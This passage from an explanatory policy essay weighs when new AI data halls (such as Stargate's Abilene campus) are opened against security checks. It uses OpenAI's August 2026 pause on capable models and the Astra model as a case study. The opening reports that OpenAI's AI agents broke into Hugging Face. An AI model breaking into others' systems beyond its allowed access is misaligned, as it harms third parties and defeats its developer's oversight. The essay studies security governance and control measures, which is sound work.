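OpenAI's actions in August 2026 show that a leading developer can stop its own work when security falls short. In July, its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Immediately afterwards, OpenAI paused runs in its research clusters in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each run to decide what could restart.

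On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's internal safety policy. A model at that level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments and stronger protection for the model's weights.

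Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave more detail. For two weeks, the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and a significant number of Astra jobs were still on hold. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure.

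Two features of the pause would carry over to a building handover. First, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework had already committed the company to pausing development at the Critical level, so nobody had to invent a reason to stop under pressure. Second, OpenAI made stopping the default in an emergency. If its teams can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. A campus could likewise keep a hall closed until it passes its tests, instead of opening it unless someone proves a fault.

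But OpenAI stopped software that it controlled and could pause on its own authority, and no building contractor was waiting for payment. The chips may also have done other work in the meantime, whereas an empty hall earns nothing. The company judged for itself when its controls were good enough, after a public break-in. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had added urgency. Fortune (2026) reports that by 1 September OpenAI was preparing a limited release of Astra. The pause is good evidence that a developer can bear the cost of a short stop, but weak evidence that OpenAI, Oracle and Crusoe could agree to keep a finished building closed.

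### The case for speed, and the replies

The companies behind Stargate said they were putting speed first to beat China, according to Chow, and President Trump promised emergency declarations to help them build. On this view, speed is itself a security interest, because a rival state that took the lead in AI could gain a military and economic advantage that site security at Abilene would not offset.

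This argument depends on the rival being unable to copy the result. If the rival's intelligence service can steal the weights, a faster launch gives the rival a better model sooner, and it pays none of the $3.9 billion. The argument is stronger for work that produces nothing worth stealing, and for holds that guard against minor risks. A one-week hold on one of eight equal buildings also delays only an eighth of the campus's computing power by a week.

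A better security argument for building fast than the one about China is that it shortens the time crews work beside live buildings. If crews had finished Abilene's last two buildings 30 days earlier, with six already live, they would have removed 180 of the campus's 1,141 live-building days (one live building beside construction for one day). The gain shrinks if they save those days by adding workers and night shifts, since both make the site harder to guard.

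A compromise is to run less sensitive work in a new hall first, such as publicly available models, while testers finish the checks that protect secret ones. If the less sensitive work earned 80 percent of what the hall could earn, delaying only the sensitive work would cost about $430,000 a day instead of $2.1 million. OpenAI did something similar in August when it restarted research jobs one at a time as they met the new rules, and moved its safety and alignment work to the stricter environments first.

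Others reply that exceptions spread. Nobody seems to have documented this in an AI data hall, but fire watches at nuclear plants that lasted for years show how it could happen. A hall might open for public models only. Months later, a training run needs more capacity, and a manager asks to use the hall's chips for two weeks. By then, finishing the remaining checks would mean interrupting service to paying customers, so it would cost more than it would have before opening.

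Encryption keys can make the limit harder to ignore than a written policy. If the security team releases the keys for protected models only to halls that have passed security acceptance, a manager who wants an exception has to ask for a key, and the request leaves a record. Someone with enough authority could still order the team to release the key. The keys also don't protect against a device hidden in the hall during its first months, so testers would have to repeat the search before secret models arrive.
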